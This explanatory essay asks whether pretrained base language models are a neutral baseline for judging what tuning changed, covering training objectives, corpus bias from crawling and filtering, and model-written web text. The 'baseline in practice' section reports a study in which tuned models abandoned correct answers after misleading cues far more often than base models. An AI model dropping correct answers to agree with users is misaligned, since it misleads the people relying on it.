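# Are Base Models a Neutral Baseline for Judging What Tuning Changed?

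## What a base model is and what "neutral baseline" can mean

A base model is a large language model that has been pretrained but not yet tuned. In pretraining, the long first phase, a developer trains a neural network to predict text. Tuning, also called post-training, is the further training that turns the model into an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude. Part of its purpose is alignment, which means getting the model to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests and generally behave as its developers intend. Some developers publish both the base checkpoint (a saved copy of the network's parameters) and the tuned one, so anyone with enough computing power can ask both the same questions and compare the answers.

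Researchers often compare a tuned model with its base model, and they usually attribute the difference to tuning. If the tuned model agrees with its user more often than the base model does, it is reasonable to conclude that tuning probably made it more agreeable. But comparing the two checkpoints can't show that the base model is a natural or unbiased starting point, something like an average of what humans write and think, though people often treat it as one. This problem is easy to miss because people use the word "neutral" for several different claims.

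### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining makes real text more probable under the model. At each position in each document, the training software takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the average of these numbers, which is called the loss. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on tuning, gives this as the usual objective for modern language models. The loss doesn't measure truth or helpfulness, so if web pages keep getting a date wrong, predicting the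 wrong date lowers the loss.

Towards the end of pretraining, many developers now switch to a mixture with more code, more mathematics and some text in the form of instructions and answers, a phase they call midtraining. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) point out in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised data with general data, and it is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. They pretrained small models on web text, introduced different mixtures partway through, and then fine-tuned every model in the same way. With a mixture that was 20% code, their largest model reached a loss of 1.888 on Python code after fine-tuning, compared with 2.174 for a control pretrained only on web text. A mixture of instruction data made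 almost no difference. So the checkpoint that a developer releases as "base" may already have gone through midtraining, which can affect the result of tuning.

Tuning comes in three main kinds. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but applies it to prompts paired with good responses. In preference optimisation, people or other models mark the better of two responses, and training makes responses of the preferred kind more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to these comparisons, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on them directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and training reinforces the correct attempts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used all three, with about a million instruction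 examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand reinforcement learning prompts. Recipes have grown since, and Lambert describes recent models, including DeepSeek V4, whose developers train ten or more specialist models and then distil them into one. "The effect of tuning" can therefore mean the combined effect of many separate training runs.

In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt is "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, John McCain, an executive order, a deadline under a gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute tuned from that base model, replies that Bush was president, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The base model's output looks like a scraped web page because that is the kind of document in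 which such a phrase appears. A direct question may not help, since a base model can continue "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Anyone who wants a base model's "view" on something first has to get it to produce text that counts as an answer.

### What perfect training would reproduce

Why would anyone expect a model like this to be neutral? The best reason is mathematical, and it needs two quantities.

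Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

An outcome that is certain has zero entropy, a fair coin has one bit, and four equally likely continuations of a sentence have two. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from p when using q to predict them instead of p. It is never negative and is zero only when p and q are the same distribution. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ, so KL divergence isn't a true distance.

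Now let p be the distribution of text in the training data and q the model. The pretraining loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x). Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) splits it in two:

cross-entropy(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Suppose that after some phrase the corpus continues with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time, which gives an entropy of about 0.88 bits. A model that gives each word 50% has a loss of 1 bit, of which 0.12 is KL divergence. A model that gives "tea" 90% and "coffee" 10% has a loss of 1.10 bits. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.88 bits when the model gives exactly 70% and 30%, and further training on this corpus cannot lower it.

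Training can't change H(p), which is a property of the data. It can only shrink the KL term, which reaches zero only when q equals p, so perfect training reproduces the corpus distribution. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write out the identity for every context length, where the loss approaches a floor equal to the entropy of the next token given the preceding ones. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) uses the same split to interpret measured training curves. It treats the part of the loss that never goes away as an estimate of the data's entropy, and the part that shrinks with more compute as an approximation of the KL divergence, given some plausible assumptions about the limit of infinite data and compute.

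This result supports a kind of neutrality, since pretraining favours one text over another only to the extent that it occurs more often in the data. But p is the distribution of text in one particular dataset, after the developer has filtered and weighted it. The identity holds for any p, so it doesn't show that p is the distribution of human beliefs or behaviour. Cagnetta and colleagues tested their theory on text from Wikipedia and on TinyStories, a corpus of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated, and it fitted both. A model trained perfectly on TinyStories would have a KL divergence of zero, but it would reproduce machine-written fiction, and there would be no grounds for saying it represented anybody.

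The tea example has the same problem on a small scale. The drink is tea in 70% of the *texts*. To conclude that 70% of people drink tea, one would have to assume that tea drinkers and coffee drinkers write equally often about their drink, that they write truthfully, and that the developer's filters kept both kinds of page at the same rate.

Real base models also don't match p exactly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that an optimal model would match the training distribution but would need a prohibitive amount of data. They prove that a well-trained base model will produce some falsehoods even if its corpus contains none. This happens because arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

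Small errors also build up in long outputs, because the model is trained to predict the next token of real text but generates by continuing its own earlier output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier measurements in which the entropy of generated text matched the model's loss on real text for the first steps, then rose as the text grew longer. A base model's output therefore differs from what people think both because the model imperfectly matches its corpus and because the corpus imperfectly represents people. More pretraining reduces only the mismatch between the model and its corpus.

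### Three claims inside one word

When someone calls a base model neutral, they may mean that it is the state before tuning, that it is a representative sample of people, or that it is free of alignment influence. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Whether a base model is the state before tuning is a historical question, settled by training records that show which checkpoint the tuning run started from. Usually it is the published base model or something close to it, but not always. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how tuning changes cooperation between models, assembled 21 checkpoints from seven model lineages and had to trace the parent in each lineage. For InternLM2, the developers had released two candidates, and the fine-tuned model's documentation pointed to the one without additional pretraining. For SmolLM2, the fine-tuned release names a parent with a longer context window, but the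 study used a different published checkpoint as the base model. These discrepancies may be small, but any difference between the true parent and the checkpoint used in its place is counted as an effect of tuning.

Full releases make it easy to check which checkpoints a tuned model came from, but they also raise the question of which one to call the base. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with published checkpoints from pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The first three come before any tuning.

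Testing whether a base model is a representative sample of people requires responses from a named group of people to the same questions, and a comparison of the spread of answers as well as the most common one. Comparing the base model with its tuned version can show at most which of the two is closer to that group. The largest suitable dataset so far comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what each participant did. Base models did better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations against instruction-tuned models and 0.14 against reasoning models. This is good evidence that base models are closer to these participants, but it doesn't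 show whether they are close enough to stand in for them. People who take part in psychology experiments are also far from a random sample of humanity.

A model may lean towards some options even before tuning. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) tested models on 20 decision scenarios, each with one option that alignment favours. Llama Base preferred that option in exactly half of them, with a mean probability of 0.49, and the paper concludes that "absent post-training, the model has no systematic directional prior". That is a fair description of the average over the 20 scenarios. But an even split isn't necessarily the human split, which could be 80 to 20, and a model that didn't understand the scenarios and picked more or less at random would also score about half.

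Whether a base model is free of alignment influence depends on what shaped it, which its outputs alone can't establish. A model that never refuses a request may still have some dispositions that come from a curated corpus. Developers can shape later behaviour through the data they filter out or add before tuning starts, and the web now contains plenty of text by and about AI assistants. An audit of the training data helps, but an experiment that varies the pretraining data and keeps the tuning the same is better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) ran such an experiment. Some of its models had filtered data, and some had extra documents about aligned AI, added throughout pretraining, in midtraining or in a further phase afterwards. All of them then went through DPO. The paper argues that the discussion of AI in the pretraining data changes how aligned the resulting model is. If so, base models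 differ in alignment before anyone tunes them.

One of the three claims can be true of a base model when another is false. A model pretrained only on English novels from before 1900 would be the true ancestor of anything tuned from it and free of alignment influence, but it would be a very poor sample of living people. A developer could also deliberately make a base model representative, at least on a national survey's questions, by weighting the corpus until the model's answers matched the survey.

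### The base model as a baseline in practice

Most uses of the base model rest on the claim that it is the state before tuning, and the simplest use is to compare evaluation results before and after. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) looked at cases where a model gets a question right and then receives a misleading cue, such as a suggested wrong answer. In one lineage with released checkpoints, the share of cases in which the model abandoned its correct answer rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. A jump that large is strong evidence that tuning changed something, but it is less clear what. The paper allows that tuning may have changed more broadly how the models use context, so a base model may look independent only because it mostly ignores cues.

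Kalai and colleagues also use a before-and-after comparison. They reprint OpenAI's plots of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities the pretrained model assigned to its answers matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning. They argue that the pretraining objective itself produces this kind of calibration. But calibration is a much weaker property than matching the corpus, because by their measure a model that spread its probability evenly over all possible texts would be perfectly calibrated.

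Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) use the starting model to measure a loss of diversity. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, they trained models towards one side of disagreements over cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, and with more training they also became worse at taking the opposite side when prompted to. The paper's "base policy" is the model that training starts from. One of these was GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't a base model because OpenAI had already tuned it, but it is still a good baseline for measuring the effect of one added round of training.

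Comparisons of internals work in a similar way. A crosscoder learns a common dictionary of features for two networks and sorts them into base-only, chat-only and shared. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that it can label a concept chat-only when the base model also has it in another form. A simpler method subtracts the base model's activations from the tuned model's. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, shows that the usual version includes an effect of formatting, because the tuned model's input has a chat template and the base model's doesn't. Without a control for the template, one common measure of how complex the change was came out two to four times too high.

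The last use is inside tuning itself. In RLHF, the training objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, r its reward and π the model in training. A large β keeps the model close to the reference, and a small one lets it move further away to gain reward. The best policy under this objective is the reference with its probabilities reweighted towards high-reward responses. According to Lambert, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, and sometimes an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint, rather than the base model. A KL figure from such a run therefore measures the distance from a model that has already had a good deal of tuning. The divergence also runs in the opposite direction from the one in pretraining. It averages over the new model's own responses, so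 it rises sharply when the model gives responses that are improbable under the reference, but hardly at all when the model stops giving some kinds of response. Developers include the penalty to stop the model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, which doesn't require the reference to be neutral, only a decent model.

### Why it is still the natural comparison

Despite these caveats, it is hard to think of a better starting point than the base model for finding out what tuning did to a given model. The two share an architecture, a tokenizer and a pretraining corpus, and the tuned model begins with the base model's knowledge, prejudices and gaps. These shared factors largely cancel when the two are compared, whereas comparing the tuned model with a survey or another company's model mixes their effects with those of tuning. The base model doesn't have to be typical of anything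 for this to work, just as a doctor measuring how a diet changed a patient's weight doesn't need the starting weight to be healthy or average.

Binz and colleagues show why it is useful to compare tuned models with their base models. From one generation of Alibaba's Qwen models to the next, the base models became better at predicting human responses. Meanwhile, the gap between base and instruction-tuned models widened from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Someone who looked only at the tuned models would have seen the sum of these two opposing trends and might have concluded that little was changing.

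A base model is also more informative when the tuning was light. Lambert likens a base model to the chassis of a racing car, which sets most of the potential that a team spends the season drawing out. The Allen Institute raised one small model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48 mainly by redoing its post-training. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million to train its base model. When tuning is that light, the base model contains most of what there is to explain. Lambert expects the analogy to fit less well as laboratories spend more of their computing on reinforcement learning.

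The cancelling also removes everything that happened before the base checkpoint, including anything the developer did there on purpose. Suppose two laboratories produce assistants that behave identically, but one put thousands of exemplary assistant conversations into midtraining and the other left all of that to tuning. The before-and-after difference will be small at the first laboratory and large at the second. A researcher who used it to measure how much alignment training had shaped each assistant would greatly underestimate the effect on the first.

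## Whose writing the pretraining corpus contains

A perfectly trained base model would reproduce its corpus, so it would represent people only as well as the corpus does. Some people write a great deal online and most write little. A crawler fetches part of what they publish, filters discard most of that, and the developer decides how often to train on the rest. Each step can raise some writers' share of the training text and lower others'.

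Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, A and B, and people in A write nine times as much online as people in B. A then accounts for 90% of the text. If a filter keeps 40% of A's pages and 20% of B's, then out of every 100 pages, 36 of A's and 2 of B's remain, so A makes up 94.7% of the corpus. A model that matched this corpus perfectly would write like group A about 95% of the time, although half the population belongs to group B.

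In general, the factors multiply:

share of a group ∝ people × text per person × chance that the crawler fetches it × chance that it passes the filters × training weight

Moderate advantages at several steps can therefore combine into a very large one. Even if the filter had kept both groups' text at the same rate, the ratio would have stayed at 9 to 1, however strict the filter was.

### Who writes, and what a crawler reaches

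Web content is already unrepresentative before anyone builds a dataset from it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a minority of active users produces most of the web's content, and that people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries are overrepresented among them. Both claims come from Baeza-Yates (2018), so the proportions may have changed since. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) adds that younger men write a disproportionate share of the text in Common Crawl, and that English usually makes up nearly half of a month's crawl.

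Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages published by a small nonprofit of the same name. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version of the archive. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens in GPT-3's training data. Baack also stressed that the archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it.

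One reason is that Common Crawl allocates the two to three billion addresses in each crawl mainly by harmonic centrality. This measure adds up 1/d over all other hosts, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from that host to the one being scored. A site's score rises as more sites link to it, directly or through other sites, so a forum that few outsiders link to scores low however many people write there. Baack argued that this makes digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included.

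Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, tested such a ranking in a simulation that could fetch only 10% of the pages. Compared with random order, fetching hosts in order of harmonic centrality roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .fr or .ke), which considerably reduced geographical variety. The gain in quality was often small, since the ranking collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as random order, depending on the quality classifier.

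The effect also persists from crawl to crawl. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) fitted a statistical model to the crawls of 2020 to 2025 and estimated that about 40% of the domains form a core that appears in every crawl. The rest appear in only some crawls, so the core makes up more than 40% of the domains in any single one. They point out that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

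Common Crawl's crawler doesn't log in to websites, so much of social media is missing, as Stoltz and colleagues note. People who write only in closed groups contribute nothing. The crawler does collect many paywalled articles, because many news sites send the full article first and then run code in the reader's browser to check for a subscription, and the crawler never runs that code. The archive holds millions of articles from papers such as the *New York Times* and *The Economist*, according to an investigation by *The Atlantic* described in PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Skrenta (2025), writing as Common Crawl's director in *Setting the Record Straight*, said that the organisation does not go behind paywalls. The paywalled articles gave professional journalists more weight in the corpus. They may now be losing some of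 it, because Common Crawl's crawler is now the one the thousand largest websites block most often, though blocking doesn't affect pages already in the archive.

Minimum-length filters also exclude pages with little text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) counted 194.9 billion page captures in the archive, of which 58% yielded at least 500 characters of text. Any such minimum presumably reduces the share of writing from people who publish mainly pictures, video or short remarks.

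### Regions

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to measure where web text comes from. They tried to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora built from Common Crawl. They used country endings and language settings in the web addresses, along with a table of 1.3 million known address patterns. They then grouped the documents by language and region, and sorted each group's topics into 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge, values and social context.

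Every one of the 266 combinations of category and world region had at least 50 documents, but the number of documents varied more than a hundredfold between regions. The gap was far wider when documents were grouped by language and country, with 1.33 billion in British English and 546 in Chichewa from Malawi. At this finer level, nearly 10% of the combinations fell below the 50-document threshold.

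These figures are rough. The method found a region for only 25.6% of the documents, and a web address is weak evidence of where the author lives. Even among the highest-confidence labels, only 41% matched the locale declared on the page. British English is probably the largest group because many British sites use .uk, whereas most American sites use endings like .com that identify no country. But such errors can't plausibly explain a millionfold gap, so the conclusion that the distribution is extremely uneven still holds.

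The number of documents in a language can also overstate how many people wrote them. In 34% of the language-region groups, more than half the documents came from one domain, and 83 groups came entirely from a single domain, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations.

### What the filters keep

Filters for language, toxicity and quality determine how much of the crawl reaches training. Many pipelines apply language filters first. Ziems and colleagues report that these filters are unreliable for minority dialects and languages with little text online, so some of this writing is discarded because its language can't be identified.

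Quality filters then score the remaining text. The developers of GPT-3 trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. Gururangan and others showed in 2022, as Ziems and colleagues recount, that such filters favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. More recent developers often choose a filter because models trained on its output score better on benchmarks, which were not designed to represent a population.

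Ostendorff ran ten classifiers over three million pages and found that the choice of filter matters a great deal. The one used for DCLM, an open research corpus, gave English sites a median score of 0.0005 and other sites 0.29. A classifier from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus scored English sites higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.37 for the rest. This makes little difference in a pipeline that has already removed everything but English, but in a mixed one the two filters would shift the balance of languages in opposite directions. Roughly half the variation in scores was between sites rather than between pages of the same site. A quality filter therefore tends to keep or discard much of a site together, and a community that writes mostly on one site can lose most of its text.

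Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on five samples of about 100,000 English pages each. They identified the people mentioned in the pages, looked up their gender and origin in a knowledge base, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. A widely used list of banned words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, largely because the list targets pornography. A quality filter trained on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had upvoted, removed more of the mentions of Western men (45%) than of Western women (33%).

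Before any filtering, though, the samples mentioned men 3.7 times as often as women. By the same figures, the ratio after the OpenWebText filter would be about 3.0. Even the strongest of these filters changed the balance by much less than the existing imbalance. The knowledge base contains more men than women, which exaggerates the ratio. The study also counted the people mentioned in texts, who may be quite different from the people who write them.

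Dialect is more direct evidence of who wrote a text. African American Language (AAL) is a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. For example, its speakers can leave out "is", as in "he at home". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran a dialect classifier over 12 open corpora and counted the documents for which AAL was the most likely label. Some of their results are below.

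| Corpus | Documents from Common Crawl | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 100% | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 78% | 0.12% |
| C4 without its block list | 100% | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 3% | 0.08% |
| C4 | 100% | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 100% | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 88% | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 100% | 0.0009% |

Two comparisons in these data isolate the effect of a single filter. C4's block list, which drops every page containing a banned word, removed 37% of the documents labelled AAL and about 8% of all documents. It therefore kept other text about one and a half times as often as text labelled AAL, fairly close to the factor of two in the example above. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only the educational pages in FineWeb, has an AAL share about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. A filter for educational value can thus cut a dialect's share much more than a filter for offensive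 words does.

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of AAL and mainstream texts from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the AAL texts. It is less certain how much of this is due to the dialect, because the classifier that picked the texts makes many mistakes. When three native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found AAL features in only 23% of the texts that the classifier had labelled AAL with more than 90% confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a good filter ought to remove. In a second experiment, which used genuine sources of the dialect, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcribed conversation than lyrics or tweets. But there were no mainstream texts of the same kinds for comparison, so this result can't isolate the effect of the dialect. The filters probably penalise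 the dialect, but these experiments don't show by how much.

### How developers weight sources and years

Few developers train on the web alone. They add books, scientific papers, code and reference works, and may train on some of these several times over. If source s has weight w_s and text distribution p_s, the corpus distribution is

p(x) = Σ w_s · p_s(x), with the weights adding up to 1

Developers choose how much weight each source gets. Suppose that in the example 10% of the corpus came from an added source that only group A wrote. B's share would fall from 5.3% to 4.7%. If the developer trained on that source three times for every pass over the rest, its weight would rise to 25% and B's share would fall to 3.9%, leaving A ahead by about 24 to 1. The Pile added medical publications, code repositories and collections of books, and additions like these give more weight to researchers,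 programmers and published authors. A developer could also use the weights to favour group B. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers now describe their filtering only in general terms, so for many commercial base models, nobody outside the company can work out how the choice of corpus changed any group's share.

A corpus's content also depends on when its text was crawled. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, sorted three corpora by crawl year: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). In all three, documents grew longer and easier to compress. The mixes of topics and parts of speech moved steadily away from those of 2013, as did the documents' average position in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The drift within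 one corpus could be as large as the distance between two corpora.

Thomas and colleagues then trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each corpus and tested it on every other year. To allow for some years being harder to predict than others, they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here s is the training year and t is the test year. The extra loss grew steadily with the gap between them, and it grew faster when the test year was later.

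Part of this drift reflects changes in what people write, and part comes from the crawler. The sharpest jump came in 2017, when the number of different hosts doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two. That year, Common Crawl began adding pages within two links of the million most popular domains. Changes in filtering explain little, since average quality scores stayed nearly constant in FineWeb and DCLM. Machine-written text can't explain trends that began years before ChatGPT. A base model trained on all these years mixes different sets of writers as well as different periods, so a comparison with a survey taken today would partly reflect the age of the text, even if the crawl had been representative in every year.

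### Can a prompt bring a minority back?

One reply is that small shares don't matter much in a large model. Five percent of a trillion-token corpus is still 50 billion tokens, which is more than enough to learn from, and a user who wants group B's way of writing can ask for it.

The mathematics supports this up to a point. Suppose a prompt contains a cue, such as a place name or a turn of phrase, that is 50 times as common in B's text as in A's. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the continuation comes from B's text rise from 1:18 to 50:18, a probability of 74%, which more than offsets the skew. The region data also give the reply some support. In an earlier version of Al Ghussin and colleagues' analysis, which used a sample with about a fiftieth of the English text, the Caribbean appeared to be missing altogether. In the full collection, it appeared in every cultural category.

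But a cue can only bring out what the corpus contains. For Chichewa that was 546 documents, and an imperfect model learns rare material worst, as with the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' proof. A more awkward problem is that a cue brings out all the text associated with it, whoever wrote it. Among the C4 texts that did have AAL features, native speakers judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-generated, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing. C4's block list had also changed how the dialect appears in the corpus, for instance by making the missing verb much rarer relative to other features. Deas and colleagues audited corpora and did not test prompted models, but a model that had learned this corpus perfectly would answer a request for AAL with about as much imitation as authentic AAL. More careful prompting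 might help, if the prompter knows the dialect well enough to tell the two apart.

The reply is therefore partly right about what a model *can* produce, but most comparisons with a base model measure what it produces by default. Without a cue, ten independent samples from the model in the example would include nothing from group B 58% of the time. A researcher could instead prompt for each group in turn and weight the answers by the groups' sizes. That might give a fair picture of the population, but the fairness would come from the census figures and the researcher's choice of groups.

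The default also decides how a change from tuning looks. Suppose tuning moved the model in the example from 18 to 1 to an even split, so that it matched the population exactly. Its KL divergence from the base model would be

½ log₂(0.5 / 0.947) + ½ log₂(0.5 / 0.053) ≈ 1.16 bits

while a tuned model that kept the ratio of 18 to 1 would score zero. Anyone who took the base model as neutral would conclude that the first tuning run had introduced a bias towards group B.

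## Model-written text and assistant data in pretraining

Language models now write part of the pretraining corpus, and most models that the public uses have already been tuned. A new base model pretrained on their output can therefore pick up habits from the older models' alignment training before anyone has tuned it.

Model-written text gets into pretraining data in two ways. People publish chatbot output on the web, and crawlers collect it. Developers also add model-written text on purpose, either by having a model rewrite web pages or by including the kind of question-and-answer examples normally used in supervised fine-tuning. Nobody decides how much arrives from the web, and it is hard to measure. The deliberate additions are easier to trace when developers publish their recipes, and they are probably the larger source in some recent models.

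### How much of the web comes from models

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored the text with Open Pangram, a detector whose scale runs from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted the pages that scored 0.2 or more, which made up 10% of those from the July 2026 crawl.

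That crawl includes many pages that have been online for years. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35%. The 35% figure is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code. Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that the dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only new pages. The researchers sampled English pages from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, took the earliest saved copy of each and ran its longest paragraph through Pangram's commercial detector. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly none before ChatGPT.

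The two 35% figures cover different periods, so they agree less closely than they seem to. Pew's covers everything dated from late 2022 to July 2026, including the early months when few people used chatbots, while the other covers only what was new in mid-2025. Both also depend on detectors from the same company, so they may share the same errors. Still, they give good reason to think that a corpus of recent pages contains far more AI text than one with pages of all ages.

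AI text also differs from the rest of the web in ways that people often attribute to tuning. A sentiment classifier gave the AI pages in Dolezal and colleagues' sample an average positivity of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the others, and the AI pages were about a third more similar to one another in meaning. Some of these differences may arise because people use chatbots for particular kinds of page, such as marketing. Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as frequent between early 2023 and early 2026, and the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction nearly three times as frequent. A base model trained on these pages would learn to write a little more like a chatbot, so a researcher who compared it with its tuned version would attribute less of that style to tuning.

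### Why the estimates disagree

A third estimate is much higher. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* covers 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and estimates that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Among English pages, the share is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure from the same archive a month earlier. Both studies used Open Pangram.

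Detector error is the obvious suspect. Let p be the true share of AI pages, s the detector's sensitivity (the share of AI pages it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of human pages it flags by mistake). Then

flagged share = s · p + f · (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Crawls from before 2022 can be used to estimate f, because almost nothing in them can be AI text. Pew's analysis flagged about 1% of pages from that period. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the detector flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the old bilingual ones. These flags seem to be mistakes, because a stronger commercial detector checked 20,100 of the old pages and flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open detector had flagged. The false alarms also clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates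 triggered them.

A false-positive rate of 28.5% can greatly inflate a raw count of AI-written pages. If 20% of bilingual pages were AI text and the detector caught 72.5% of them, its measured sensitivity on English text, it would flag 37% of bilingual pages, and about three in five of those flags would be wrong. In other languages, missed text is the bigger problem, since the detector caught only 36% of the non-English AI text in a benchmark.

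For English pages, however, detector error can't explain most of the gap. Putting Pew's 10% into the formula, with f at 1% and s at 72.5%, gives a true share of about 13%. For the true share to be 32.8%, the detector would have to catch only 28% of AI pages at the threshold Pew used. That is possible because the two studies set different thresholds. They also gave the detector different text. Pew used the whole body text of each page, which can include menus and other clutter, while the larger study extracted the main text and dropped pages with less than 500 characters of it.

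The larger study has the better method for correcting errors, but its figure is still uncertain. It combines two detectors for English pages, and by its own estimates one of them barely beat chance on web text, so the result depends mostly on the other, Open Pangram. Probably between a tenth and a third of the English pages in a mid-2026 crawl contain a substantial amount of AI text. The rise since 2022 is much more certain than the current share. In the larger study, the overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

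### From pages to training tokens

Even if the exact share of AI pages were known, the share of AI text in a training corpus could differ, because developers count text in tokens and long pages have more tokens than short ones. Developers also filter pages, remove duplicates, repeat some sources and combine many years of crawls. By the growth rates just given, AI pages averaged about 6% across the crawls from 2019 to August 2026, although they made up 24% of the last one.

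Web pages are also only one source of pretraining data. General web text supplies 14.9% of the pretraining tokens for the reasoning model described in Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). If 6% of that text were AI-written, AI text from the web would make up 0.9% of the corpus. In a mix like GPT-3's, where about 85% came from web sources, the same rate would give about 5%.

Both results depend on the doubtful assumption that AI pages are as long as human ones and equally likely to pass the filters. AI text is most common on the sites with the fewest links from elsewhere (27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% on the sites with the most links). It is also nearly five times as common on .com sites as on .edu and .gov sites. A filter that favours universities and well-known institutions would therefore remove much of it, but one that selects for clear, explanatory prose might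 favour chatbot text. Surveys of web pages also leave out code repositories, which supply 54.6% of the tokens in Microsoft AI's mix.

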